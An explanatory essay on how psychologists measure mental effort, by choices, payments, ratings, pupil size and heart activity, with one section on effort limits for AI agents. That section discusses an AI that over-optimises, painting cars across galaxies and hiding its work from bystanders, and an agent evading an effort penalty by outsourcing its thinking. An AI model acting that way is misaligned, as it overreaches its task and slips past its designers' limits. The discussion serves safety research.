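# How mental effort is measured in people, and what it suggests for AI agents with limited effort

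## What mental effort is and why AI researchers look at it

Mental effort is the intensity of deliberate thinking that a person puts into a task. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it because people avoid hard thinking when they can, and often stop before they reach the best answer. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave twenty people a computer version of the knapsack problem, where the aim is to pick the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Each person worked on eight problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt, and earned more the closer the chosen set came to the best possible value. On average, people submitted an answer after 172 seconds, with more than a minute left. Their answers reached 97.4% of the maximum value, compared with about 85% for an algorithm that fills the knapsack at random, but they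 found the best set in only 37.4% of attempts.

So a typical participant got most of the way to the best answer and stopped, although time remained and a better answer would have paid more. They may have reached a real limit, because something in the brain had run low or the problem was too big to hold in mind. Or they may have been able to continue but stopped in response to a signal that more thinking was not worth the effort. An observer would see much the same behavior in both cases.

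The knapsack study does not decide between them. Murawski and Bossaerts told people to submit when they believed they had found the solution, so some early answers may come from people who wrongly thought they had finished. The average gain from further search also fell to zero quickly, yet participants spent most of their search time beyond that point. If they were weighing the effort of searching against its benefits, they were not doing it very precisely.

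### Effort, difficulty, feeling and performance

Researchers have no agreed definition of effort. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort* (Hack, Halperin and Wolff, 2026) surveys the definitions in use from sports science to neuroscience and finds several that rest on different assumptions. One influential proposal, by the psychologist Amitai Shenhav and colleagues in 2017, treats effort as the set of processes that accounts for the difference between what a person could do on a task, given its demands and their own capacity, and what they actually do. Shepherd, in *Conscious cognitive effort in cognitive control*, gives the example of someone who is capable of performing at level 10 and performs at level 8.

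Shepherd doubts that this can be right as it stands. A person can put effort into the wrong mental operation and do badly, and trying harder at a very easy task may change nothing, so performance depends on more than effort. Defining effort more narrowly, as the intensity of deliberate thinking, allows for both of his cases. It also separates effort from several things that people confuse with it in everyday speech.

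Mental effort is different from difficulty. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, give the example of a degraded image, which can be hard to make out without being effortful, because past a certain point more thinking doesn't help. People also seem able to tell the two apart. *Metacognitive Ratings on Cognitive Tasks*, a study of children with and without ADHD, cites evidence that ratings of a task's difficulty are distinct from ratings of how hard one tried.

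How hard thinking feels (perceived effort) can also differ from how much thinking a person does (exerted effort). Researchers usually measure perceived effort through ratings and choices, and exerted effort through performance or bodily signs such as heart rate and pupil size. *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance* reports that the two tend to match in studies of mental workload but differ in studies of mental fatigue, where people engage less with a task the longer they stay on it. The opposite mismatch occurs in flow, a state of absorption in which a person concentrates closely but hardly notices any strain.

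When asked "how much effort did that take?", a person may report how much the task demanded of them or how much they chose to give. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* treats these as separate quantities, and *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* similarly distinguishes the resources a task recruits automatically from the engagement a person controls. Chosen effort matters more for explaining why people stop, because they can withhold it.

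Finally, performance is a poor measure of effort. *Not so smart?* tested so-called smart drugs on people solving knapsack problems, again with a four-minute limit, and concluded that the drugs increased effort but lowered its quality.

### Automatic and controlled processing

Much mental work takes no effort. The early stages of vision and the control of balance happen quickly and without awareness, and they do not seem to be subject to the limits that constrain mental arithmetic. Psychologists call such processing automatic, in contrast to controlled processing, which draws on cognitive control, the ability to override habit and steer attention and action toward a goal.

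The Stroop task puts the two in conflict. Participants see the names of colours printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour, ignoring the word. When the word "red" appears in red ink, reading it and looking at its colour lead to the same answer. When it appears in green ink, a practised reader can't help reading "red" and has to hold that answer back to say "green". People are slower and make more mistakes on these conflicting items. The extra work lies in overriding the habit of reading, since the colour itself is no harder to see.

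The boundary is not sharp, and practice moves tasks across it (even reading is laborious for children). *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* places tasks on a continuum from effortless, highly automatised ones to ones that rely heavily on self-control or voluntary attention. Its example of a fairly easy task is watching an unemotional film about animals and then answering simple questions about it, which takes some attention and memory but not much effort.

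The N-back task has an advantage over Stroop for studying effort, because an experimenter can raise the demand in steps by increasing N. Participants see one letter at a time and say whether it matches the one N letters earlier. In the sequence B, F, B, K, F, K with N set to 2, the third and sixth letters are matches, because the same letter appeared two places before each of them. The fifth letter, F, is what researchers call a lure. It appeared recently, but three places back, so a participant who relies only on a sense of having seen it will wrongly call it a match.

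With N set to 1, the same sequence contains no matches, and the task is much simpler. A person holds each letter in mind and compares it with the next. In the 2-back, they must also keep track of which letter came in which position, update those positions every time a new letter arrives, and resist the lures. The letters and the two possible answers stay the same, so a change in how people behave probably comes from the change in demand. As N rises, people report more effort, and they tend to prefer the lower level when given the choice. Otto and colleagues also cite experiments in which participants gave up money or accepted physical pain to avoid the hardest versions. Any account of why effort is unpleasant therefore has to explain why a 3-back feels worse than a 2-back when the letters are the same.

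### Three meanings of "limited"

Almost all researchers in the field accept that people can do only a limited amount of hard thinking, but they mean at least three different things by this.

Thinking may use up a bodily resource, which runs down as a person works until rest or food restores it. Hack and colleagues describe a family of accounts based on this idea. In a marathon runner, the obvious candidate is the glucose that feeds the muscles, and some researchers have looked for an equivalent in the brain.

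Or thinking may occupy a capacity, as a call occupies a telephone line. The call doesn't use up the line, which is free again as soon as the call ends, but a second call can't get through in the meantime. This would limit how much a person can do at once. Otto and colleagues support this idea with evidence that people can do two demanding tasks together only after extreme amounts of practice, and then mostly when the tasks overlap little in what people see and how they respond.

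Or a person may be able to keep thinking hard but count the effort as a drawback, which they weigh against what they expect to gain. The effort cost is the amount by which having to think hard lowers an option's value to the person choosing. Economists and psychologists have long found this description natural because it fits the "law of least effort", the century-old conjecture that people tend to avoid demanding courses of action.

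Each reading explains the knapsack solver's behavior differently. If a fuel is running low, the person who submits at 172 seconds is partly depleted, and we would expect to see signs of this as the attempts in a session add up. Capacity clearly played some part. Murawski and Bossaerts calculated that dynamic programming, a standard computer method for such problems, would need about 109 bits of memory for the first of their eight problems, many times what human working memory holds. Participants seem to have used a less demanding method, putting in the items with the best ratio of value to weight and then swapping items in search of improvements. Limited capacity explains why they did not solve the problem as a computer might, but not why they stopped swapping with a minute left. The price reading gives the most direct explanation for that, which is that another minute of swapping was tiresome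 and promised little.

These readings can also be true together. If only one task can use a capacity at a time, using it for that task means giving up its next best use, and the value given up is an opportunity cost. Raising the reward to see whether people try harder only partly separates the readings. People often do try harder for more money, which fits the view that effort has an opportunity cost. It also suggests they had not run out of a mental fuel, since money could not replenish it. But people with some fuel left could also use more of it for a larger reward, so the result does not rule out the fuel reading.

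### Effort price and effort cap

Designers can limit a machine's effort with an effort price or an effort cap. An effort price is a deduction from the machine's reward for each unit of effort, which a large enough reward can outweigh. An effort cap is a fixed limit that no reward can raise.

Suppose each minute of searching wins half of the remaining prize money and costs 1. With a prize of 10, the first four minutes win 5, 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.6, so the searcher does best to stop after three. With a prize of 1,000, the searcher does best to stop after nine, because the tenth minute is the first to win less than it costs. The charge limits effort quite well, since a prize a hundred times larger justifies only three times as much searching, but the stopping point still depends on the size of the prize. With a cap of four minutes and no charge, the searcher would use all four minutes for either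 prize.

Both devices already appear in designs for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over a series of steps. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) uses a price. It subtracts a penalty for computing, which grows with planning time, from what the agent stands to gain. The agent stops searching once further planning would raise the penalty by at least as much as the gain. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) simulates negotiations between an AI agent that solves planning problems and another that plays the client, and in some cases it recommends a cap on the number of turns. The knapsack experiment also had a cap, a four-minute limit, but participants mostly stopped before they reached it.

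### Mild optimization and the pink car

One reason to limit an agent's effort is to save computing time. Another comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, where researchers worry that a machine would keep working past the point where it should stop.

GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization*, an entry on a site that hosts discussion among alignment researchers, illustrates the worry with a very capable AI that is asked to paint one car pink. The person hopes it will paint the car and stop, but fears it will go on to cover the galaxies in pink cars. The entry argues that this could happen even though the instruction was to paint one car, not as many as possible. Suppose the AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 if none is. It can never be entirely sure that it has scored 1, since the paint may have peeled or its cameras may be faulty. Painting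 a second car, or a millionth, slightly raises the probability that at least one is pink, and a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success ranks above a plan with a 0.999 chance. An agent that ranks its plans by this score alone therefore has a reason to keep going as long as there is matter left to paint.

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way of achieving it. The entry separates this from having a low impact on the world. An AI told to limit its side effects could still go to extremes, searching for strange ways to eliminate every last trace of them. Taylor and colleagues (2016), in a research agenda for AI safety, imagine such a system using every resource it has to keep bystanders from noticing it at work. They want a system that will "not try so hard" and will do the job pretty well, with pretty high probability, using clever enough plans. They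 observed that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked the resources and abilities to optimize harder, and that this mildness would become less dependable as systems improved.

People are an attractive model here because they are capable, general-purpose problem solvers who mostly do not behave like the pink-car machine. Someone looking for a flat, for example, takes one that is good enough and stops looking, a habit that the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Megan Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, connects this habit to the effort of thinking. Better thinking would presumably always help an animal if it took no effort, but because it does, people and animals think harder only when the benefit justifies it. Looking for an extreme plan also requires thinking. If thinking took effort for an AI in the same way, the AI might take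 the first plan that was good enough and never get as far as the extreme ones.

The hope depends on two questions that are open to dispute. The first is whether people are moderate because effort is a burden, rather than because they have modest wants or answer to other people. The second is whether human effort is limited by a penalty that is weighed against rewards or by a fixed cap. An agent built with such a penalty would work harder as the stakes rise, while one built with a cap would not. Kinniment was only weakly to moderately positive about the idea. She did not expect a straightforward version to produce stable mildness in real agents, partly because an agent might avoid the penalty by getting another system to do its thinking.

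## Measuring effort by what people will pay to avoid it

If people weigh hard thinking against its rewards, they should be willing to give something up to avoid it, and researchers can measure how much. This research began with physical work. In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that when two courses of action lead to the same reward equally often, an animal or person will "gradually learn to choose the less laborious behavior sequence". Many experiments with physical tasks support this law of less work.

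The psychologist Gordon Allport applied much the same idea to thinking in 1954, when he wrote that effort is disagreeable "except in the area of our most intense interests". But in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) reported finding no direct experimental test of the idea. Researchers had used effort to explain why people take shortcuts in arithmetic or in choosing between products, but those people might instead have been trying to save time or avoid mistakes.

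### Choosing between two decks

Kool and colleagues designed the demand selection task to separate these motives. In their first experiment, 43 people saw two face-down cards on a screen, one orange and one green, and picked one, which turned over to show a digit. If the digit was blue, they said whether it was less than five. If it was purple, they said whether it was even. They did this for 500 trials. The experimenters told them that they could move between the decks as they liked and could favour one if it began to seem preferable.

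The experimenters did not tell participants that one deck was harder. In the easy deck, the digit's colour matched the colour on the previous trial 90% of the time, so people mostly repeated the same rule. In the hard deck it matched only 10% of the time, so they had to switch rules on most trials.

The task measures how often people choose the easy deck. Someone with no preference would pick it about half the time. On average, people picked it 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 picked it more often than the hard deck.

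Saving time is unlikely to explain the preference for the easy deck, because the experimenters had said that the session would last an hour whatever people did. Avoiding mistakes doesn't explain it either, since fourteen people made more errors on the easy deck and still chose it 80% of the time. People also weren't simply trying to please the experimenters. Twelve people said they had not noticed the difference between the decks, even after being told about it, and they chose the easy deck 71% of the time. That is a small group, though, and four of the twelve did not favour the easy deck.

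Kool and colleagues then varied what made one option harder:

| Experiment | People | What made one option harder | Easy option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | Frequent switching between two number judgments | 68% |
| 2 | 24 | Frequent switching between two letter rules | 64% |
| 3 | 37 | As in experiment 1, with new symbols in each run | 67% and 61% (two groups) |
| 4 | 16 | Subtraction that requires carrying a digit | 73% |
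| 5 | 19 | As in experiment 3 | 67% |

In the first two experiments, a few people seemed to prefer the hard option, but the researchers suspected that they just liked a particular colour or side of the screen. So in experiment 3 the researchers changed the symbols and their positions from run to run, and nobody showed a strong preference for the hard option.

The hard options also took longer on each trial, so people might have avoided them to save time rather than effort. A sixth experiment tested this with a game that people won by either completely filling or completely clearing a grid of 88 squares. The keys' effects reversed with the colour of the pieces, so switching goals meant reversing which key to press for each colour. Partway through many games the board jumped, for example from nearly full to nearly empty, which could make the other goal quicker to reach. After such jumps people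 stuck with the slower goal 43% of the time, whereas at the start of a game they chose the slower goal only 34% of the time. It seems that some people accepted a longer game to avoid changing rules. Kool and colleagues acknowledged that habit could contribute to this, because people had just been practising one pairing of colours and keys.

The basic result holds in larger samples. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easy option 65% of the time. But the share varies with the tasks. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, where the harder option required people to judge which group had more items, 46 of 50 people favoured the easy option, and on average people chose it 87% of the time.

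The share of easy choices shows that people avoid effort, but it is a poor measure of how much they mind it. Someone who picks the easy deck every time might find the hard one slightly annoying or unbearable. The share also depends on whether people work out which deck is easier. Kool and colleagues found that people who were slower to switch rules before the choice task began went on to avoid switching more (a correlation of 0.54 among 19 people), which makes sense if switching was harder for them. In the sample of 811, though, people with higher IQs avoided the hard option slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). They may have been quicker to spot the easy one. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* cites evidence that people who detect the difference avoid the hard option more, but these findings don't settle how far the share reflects dislike of effort rather than success in spotting the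 easy option.

### Putting an amount on it

Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, adapted a method economists use to measure impatience. Economists ask people how much money now is as good as a larger sum later. Westbrook and colleagues asked how much money for an easy task is as good as a larger sum for a hard one, and called their method cognitive effort discounting.

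The participants were 25 adults aged 18 to 30 and 25 aged 63 to 88. Each person first practised several levels of the N-back task, up to the 6-back for the younger group and the 4-back for the older one. Then they made a series of choices between repeating a harder level for $2.00 and repeating the 1-back for less, starting at $1.00. The computer raised the next offer for the 1-back if they chose the harder level and lowered it if they chose the 1-back. The first change was 50 cents and each later change was half the previous one, so after six choices the offer was close to the amount at which the person had no preference between the two tasks.

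Suppose someone finds $1.30 for the 1-back exactly as good as $2.00 for the 3-back. Offered $1.00 for the 1-back, they choose the 3-back, so the offer rises to $1.50. They now choose the 1-back, so the offer falls to $1.25, and they choose the 3-back again. The next offers are about $1.38, $1.31 and $1.28, and the final adjustment gives $1.30. This person values the $2.00 offer at 1.30 ÷ 2.00, or 65% of its face value, and the effort cost of the 3-back is 70 cents. That is the extra cost over the 1-back, because the method assigns the 1-back no cost.

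The computer picked one of each person's choices at random, and the person had to do that task four more times for the chosen amount each time. Westbrook and colleagues told participants that payment depended on keeping up their effort, not on getting the answers right.

People valued an offer less with each increase in N. On average, younger adults valued $2.00 for the 4-back the same as $0.98 for the 1-back, and older adults valued it the same as $0.40. So younger adults would give up $1.02 to do the 1-back instead, and older adults would give up $1.60. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and speed, each extra level still lowered an offer's value by about 13 percentage points for younger adults and 21 for older adults. The extra mistakes people made on harder levels therefore do not explain the result.

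Older adults may care less about small sums of money, which would make them look more averse to effort than they are. Differences in income did not account for the age gap, but Westbrook and colleagues say they cannot rule out this explanation.

A second experiment, with 17 younger and 16 older adults, varied the size of the offer. On average, people treated a $1.00 offer for the 3-back as worth 60 cents and a $5.00 offer as worth $3.07. The amount they would give up to avoid the same task therefore rose almost in proportion to the offer, from 40 cents to $1.93. A fixed effort price of 40 cents, of the sort a designer might build into a machine, would not reproduce this, because it would make the larger offer worth $4.60. Larger rewards may also reduce the proportion people give up. Older adults discounted the $5.00 offers by a reliably smaller proportion than the $1.00 ones, and younger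 adults showed a similar but unreliable difference.

These amounts are also related to measures outside the task. People who discounted effort less scored higher on the Need for Cognition scale, a questionnaire about how much someone enjoys demanding thought. The link was modest, accounting for about 10% of the variation between people. People who discounted effort heavily also tended to discount delayed money heavily, which suggests that disliking effort may be related to poor self-control.

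A more recent design lets people turn the work down altogether. Yoshida, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Decision processes underlying effort avoidance and their relationship with metacognition*, offered 36 people 5, 10 or 20 points for counting dots and saying whether the number was odd or even. The display held 1 to 4 dots at the lowest difficulty and 13 to 16 at the highest. On each of 324 trials, people saw the reward and the difficulty and either accepted the offer or skipped it. The researchers then fitted this formula to each person's choices:

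SV = k + αR + βE + γRE

SV is the subjective value of the offer, R is the reward, E is the difficulty, and k is the person's general readiness to accept. The weights α and β set how strongly reward and difficulty affect the choice, and γ lets the effect of each depend on the other. The chance of accepting is 1/(1 + e^−SV), which is one half when SV is zero and approaches one as SV grows.

For example, suppose that k and γ are zero, α is 0.1 per point and β is −1 per difficulty level. An offer of 20 points at level 1 has a value of 2 − 1 = 1, and the person accepts it about 73% of the time. At level 2 the value is zero and they accept half the time. Raising the reward to 30 points brings acceptance back to 73%, so this person needs 10 more points to make up for one more level of difficulty. That amount is the ratio of the sizes of the two weights. It can't be read from β alone, because someone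 who chooses very consistently will have large values of both weights.

### People who want the harder task

Westbrook and colleagues point out that their method never gave people a chance to do a harder task for less money. Someone who found the 1-back boring and would have accepted less money to do the 2-back would appear to have almost no effort cost. Such people probably exist, since *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* reports that people who enjoy demanding thought are drawn to harder levels.

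A method based on foraging can detect whether people avoid hard tasks or like them. The participant harvests rewards from a patch, such as a tree whose yield shrinks with each picking, and can leave at any time for a fresh one. Leaving takes time and requires doing an easy or hard task on the way. The experimenter records the yield at which the person leaves. Suppose someone leaves a tree when the next picking would bring 6 apples if the trip is easy, but stays until it would bring only 4 if the trip is hard. They are accepting poorer harvests to put off the hard task. A person who likes hard tasks would leave earlier when the trip is hard. Since the harvests have a known value, the researcher can express the difference in money.

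Otto and colleagues count such tasks among the established ways of measuring effort costs. Bustamante and colleagues, who published one in 2023, found that a minority of participants sought out the harder trips. They also found that people who minded mental effort more tended to mind physical effort more, which would fit a shared sense of effort. *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort* later used the foraging approach and found that people avoided effort on average, but it reported a correlation of only 0.05 between mental and physical costs. The plausible range was −0.24 to 0.35, which is consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one.

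### Asking for a wage

Researchers can also ask people how much they would want to be paid for a task. In earlier work by Botvinick's group, people judged $1.89 to be fair pay for a task with frequent switching and $0.89 for one with less switching. But Westbrook and colleagues point out that naming a price for a task is different from being willing to do it at that price.

Master, Curtis and Dayan (2024), in *Wagers for work*, used an auction to get honest wage requests. They recruited 100 people online for 32 rounds of short tasks. Before each round, people saw which task was coming and asked for a wage between 1 and 5 points. The computer then drew a random offer. If the offer was above the requested wage, the person did the task and received the offer. If it was below, they did an equally long but easy task for 1 point.

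Suppose someone would do a task for 3 points but no less. If they ask for 4 and the computer offers 3.5, they miss a deal they would have accepted. If they ask for 2 and the computer offers 2.5, they have to do the task for less than they were willing to accept. Since their request decides whether they work but not what they receive, they do best to ask for exactly 3.

Master and colleagues compared similar tasks to find out which part of the work people minded. In the 1-back, people had to remember one letter. In the 3-detect, they watched for any letter that appeared three times in a row, which required keeping two items in mind. The 2-back also required two items, but with lures mixed in. On average, people asked for 2.4 points to do the 1-back, 2.4 for the 3-detect and 2.8 for the 2-back. Remembering a second item did not by itself raise the number of points people asked for, so interference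 from the lures looked like a better explanation.

People also made more errors on the 2-back, with 80% accuracy against 94% on the 3-detect. To separate these influences on the wages, Master and colleagues built models that added up the effects of the different mental operations in each round. They concluded that putting new information into memory and filtering out misleading information had the largest effects. Holding information in memory had a smaller effect, and errors had little.

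Other evidence supports the finding about interference but not the one about updating. Otto and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred tasks that required them to update memory often over tasks that required them to hold the same contents for longer. The two results may be compatible if holding information is unpleasant mainly when something threatens to disrupt it, but nobody has established this.

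### Pain and unpleasant feelings

People will also accept physical pain to avoid mental effort. In an experiment by Vogel and colleagues (2020), cited by Otto and colleagues, people had to choose between pain and a demanding N-back task, and some chose pain over the hardest levels. Because both options are unpleasant and participants had to pick one, they couldn't avoid both, and their choices didn't depend on how much they cared about a dollar. The results show that the aversion to effort is strong enough to compete with the aversion to pain, but they don't show that hard thinking feels like pain.

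Researchers mostly measure how effort feels by asking people. The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. People use it to rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort, and frustration. Researchers often average the six ratings into a single score.

Westbrook and colleagues gave participants the index, with scales from 0 to 21, after each level of the N-back. In the younger group, the average effort rating rose from 6.7 for the 1-back to 14.3 for the 3-back and 15.5 for the 4-back. Frustration rose over the same levels, from 5.9 to 11.7. Beyond the 4-back, ratings of mental demand kept climbing, to 18.4 for the 6-back, while ratings of effort stayed at about 15.6. One interpretation is that people recognised the task was getting harder but had stopped trying any harder. An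 average of all six scales would hide the difference between the two ratings.

In *The unpleasantness of thinking*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results), David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) examined whether effort and unpleasant feelings go together more generally. Otto and colleagues cite it as support for the view that mental effort can evoke negative feelings. An association between the two can't show which one causes the other, because a task that is going badly is both frustrating and demanding. But the association matters for interpreting the choice experiments, since people might avoid hard tasks without finding them unpleasant, for instance because they decided their attention was better used elsewhere.

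Ratings of effort do not always match what people will pay to avoid it. Westbrook and colleagues found that people's discounting predicted their Need for Cognition scores, but their average rating on the index did not. In *Exaggerated frontoparietal control over cognitive effort-based decision-making*, a study of young women with anorexia nervosa, the patients performed better on the N-back than the comparison group but found it more frustrating, and they rated the 4-back as particularly demanding. Yet they discounted offers for harder levels by about as much as the comparison group did, when they should have discounted them more if ratings and choices measured the same thing.

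### What the prices cannot tell us

People usually make more mistakes on hard tasks, so what looks like a dislike of effort may be a dislike of failing. Yoshida and colleagues gave points only for correct answers, so a harder offer was also a riskier one. Someone who expects to get 80% of the difficult counts right should value 20 points at 16, even if they don't mind the effort. Westbrook and colleagues paid for effort instead of accuracy, which removes the financial risk but not the embarrassment of doing badly. The older adults in their second experiment reported caring somewhat more than the younger ones about getting a high score, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Master and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by not telling people how accurate they had been, but say they could not eliminate it.

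Otto and colleagues report that the context of a task and the other options people are considering systematically bias both ratings and choices. For example, *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making* finds that people will work harder to avoid losing money than to gain it. An effort price measured with gains may therefore be too high for a situation in which people stand to lose something. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, which takes account of each person's skill, finds that people were on the whole indifferent between two fairly similar levels of difficulty, and some preferred the harder one.

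The most basic limit of these methods is that none has a unit of effort. A discounting experiment gives the value of a hard task relative to an easier one, in dollars, for a particular person and a particular sum. If two people both give up 70 cents to avoid the 3-back, they may dislike it equally, or one may dislike it twice as much and also care twice as much about money. Westbrook and colleagues warn that lower motivation is hard to separate from lower sensitivity to reward. There is also no agreed curve for how effort should grow as a task gets harder. The N-back levels are steps in the instructions, and going from 1 to 2 may not add as much effort as going from 2 to 3.

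Janczyk, Feghhi and Rosenbaum (2021), in *What matters in making demand-based decisions*, looked for a common scale for mental and physical effort by asking people whether it would be easier to do arithmetic for a while or to carry a bucket a fixed distance. People chose the bucket more often when it was empty and when the arithmetic was harder or lasted longer. The researchers could account for these choices with a single underlying quantity, which they called Φ, so people can apparently compare the two kinds of effort. But the researchers could not tell from the choices alone what Φ is. It might be expected time, a sense of strain, or something else.

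## Measuring effort in the body and brain

People choose whether to do a 3-back task before it starts, and they usually rate how hard it felt afterwards. Neither the choice nor the rating measures how much thinking they did during the task. Bodily signals can help because they change during the work and are hard to fake, but they are also hard to interpret. Hack and colleagues list fourteen kinds of measure in common use, from pupil size to blood glucose, and report that nobody has yet found a universal marker of effort.

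If a person's heart beats faster as a task gets harder, the change may reflect load (what the task demands) or the effort the person exerts. The two tend to rise together because people usually try harder at harder tasks. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen (2018) point out in *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks* that performance is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who is much slower on the conflicting items of a Stroop task may be facing a heavy demand or may be putting in too little effort to meet it. To separate load from effort, researchers need cases where demand keeps rising but effort does not, such as tasks that are too hard for people.

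### Pupil size

The pupil widens slightly when people think hard. Nerve signals to the iris fibres that open the pupil get stronger, and signals to the ring-shaped muscle that narrows it get weaker. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that readers watch this in a mirror while multiplying 81 by 17.

Much later work builds on an experiment that Kahneman and Jackson Beatty published in 1966. *Pupil Dilation as an Index of Workload* (Beatty, 1980) describes how people heard strings of three to seven digits, one per second, waited two seconds and repeated them back. The pupil widened as each digit arrived, was largest during the pause, and shrank as people reported the digits. Longer strings produced a larger pupil at the pause. Four unrelated words widened the pupil more than four digits did, and adding one to each of the four digits before reporting them widened it most.

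Beatty also compared the digit task with quite different ones. He could do this because the amount the pupil widens hardly depends on its starting width, except at the extremes. Judging whether two letters were the same barely widened the pupil. Multiplying two-digit numbers widened it much more, and understanding a complicated sentence fell in between.

The pupil stops widening when a string of digits grows beyond what people can remember, so its size does not simply follow load. Beatty reports data from Scott Peavler in which 14 people heard strings of 5, 9 or 13 digits and their pupils levelled off at about the seventh digit. Granholm, Asarnow and colleagues (1996) gave strings of the same lengths to 22 students, whose pupils levelled off at the limit of memory and then narrowed once the string went past nine digits.

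Johnson, Miller Singley and colleagues (2014), in *Task-evoked pupillometry provides a window into the development of short-term memory capacity*, tracked pupil size digit by digit in 54 adults and 69 children, who were about ten and a half on average. The adults heard 11 digits and the children 9, more than most of them could hold in short-term memory.

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil just before the digits | 3.81 mm | 3.99 mm |
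| Pupil at digit 6 | 4.09 mm | 4.21 mm |
| Pupil at digit 9 | 4.14 mm | 4.15 mm |
| Digit at which the pupil was widest | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Longest string recalled in a standard test | 7.2 | 5.5 |

The children's pupils began to narrow soon after the sixth digit, while the adults' pupils stayed wide until the end. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the children disengaged once they were overloaded and that the adults kept trying. We would expect the adults' plateau if a limited capacity was full. The children's narrowing looks more like giving up, although we can't tell from pupil size alone whether they chose to. Instructions probably matter, since van der Wel and van Steenbergen note that the pupil may narrow later if experimenters tell people to keep rehearsing.

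Comparing trials from the same person gives better evidence that the pupil reflects effort. In the antisaccade task, people must resist the habit of looking towards a target when it appears, and look away from it instead. On trials where a person's pupil had widened more in preparation, their eyes moved faster. The task was the same each time, so the difference probably came from how much the person prepared.

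Comparisons between people are less clear. In one 2-back experiment, people with larger dilations made fewer errors, but in two Stroop studies, people with larger dilations were slower on the conflicting items. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen suggest that people who struggle to ignore the word try harder to make up for it. That may be right, but the idea is difficult to test if a large dilation counts as effort whether performance is good or bad. They propose an experiment with tasks ranging from easy to so difficult that people should give up. At that point, the pupil should shrink if it follows effort and keep widening if it follows load.

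Such an experiment would have to make sure people knew the task was hopeless. Beatty describes a test in which people judged whether a second tone was higher or lower than the first. Their pupils widened more when the tones were identical, which left no correct answer, than when the difference was easy to hear. The listeners may have kept trying because they didn't realise they could not succeed.

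Pupil size also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with thinking:

- Light is the biggest problem, because it can change the pupil by several millimetres, compared with a few tenths for mental work. When Beatty presented his results to airline pilots, Sandra Hart, who later co-wrote the NASA Task Load Index, asked how he would cope with changing cockpit displays. He recommended starting in the laboratory.
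- Pressing a key to respond widens the pupil about a second and a half after the target appears, according to *Effects of Visual and Verbal Presentation on Cognitive Load*.
- Anxiety, stress and fatigue affect it as well, as *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response* notes.

Pupil dilation seems to depend less on the number of things to attend to than on how hard the task is. *Pupil dilation reveals attentional load* compared pairs of tasks that people did at the same time. Dilation differed between pairs when difficulty varied and the number of items stayed the same, but not when the number of items varied and the pairs were equally hard.

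### Heart and blood pressure

Much research on effort and the heart starts from motivational intensity theory, which Jack Brehm and Elizabeth Self set out in 1989. The theory is that people avoid wasting effort. They put in as much as a task requires, as long as they can succeed and success is worth that much to them. Otherwise they put in very little.

We can write this as a simple rule. Let D be the effort a task requires, C the most effort the person can manage, and M the most effort that success is worth to them. Then:

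effort = D if D ≤ C and D ≤ M, and close to zero otherwise

Suppose C is 8 and M is 6. The person puts 2 units of effort into a task that requires 2, and 5 into a task that requires 5. They put almost nothing into a task that requires 7, although they could do it. If a larger reward raises M to 10, they will put 7 units into that task. They still put only 2 into the easiest task, because more would be wasted. They put almost nothing into a task that requires 9, because they can't do it. On this theory, a larger reward raises effort only on tasks that the person could do but would otherwise have given up on.

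The rule applies to tasks with a fixed standard of success. In the knapsack problem, each better answer paid more, so a larger reward could justify more effort at any point.

Rex Wright linked the theory to heart activity in 1996. When a person works actively at something, the sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for action, make the heart contract more forcefully. Researchers measure this with the pre-ejection period, the time between the electrical signal that starts a heartbeat and the opening of the valve that lets blood into the aorta. A more forceful beat shortens this time. They also record systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure during each beat, which is easier to measure but depends on the blood vessels as well as the heart.

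In *Task difficulty effects on cardiac activity*, Richter, Friedrich and Gendolla (2008) tested the rule with four levels of difficulty, the last of which was impossible. Changes in the pre-ejection period and in systolic blood pressure grew over the first three levels and were small at the fourth. If these signals followed load alone, they should have been strongest at the fourth level. The drop is also hard to explain by a fuel running out, since the fourth level differed from the others in that success was impossible.

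Many studies in this field used small groups, so *A well-powered test of task difficulty effects on cardiovascular indicators* (Brinkmann, 2026) tested 114 young adults on either an easy or a difficult memory task. The difficult task produced stronger responses in the pre-ejection period, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, heart rate and the amount of blood the heart pumped. This is good evidence that the heart responds more to harder tasks, but an experiment with only two difficulty levels can't test whether the response drops when success is impossible.

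Mazeres, Brinkmann and Richter (2019), in *Implicit achievement motive limits the impact of task difficulty*, tested the theory's claim about the value of success. They gave easy or difficult arithmetic to 68 people with either a strong or a weak underlying drive to achieve. Both groups showed a small heart response on the easy task, but on the difficult task the response was stronger in people with the stronger drive. The rule predicts this, because wanting success more should matter only when the task requires a lot of effort.

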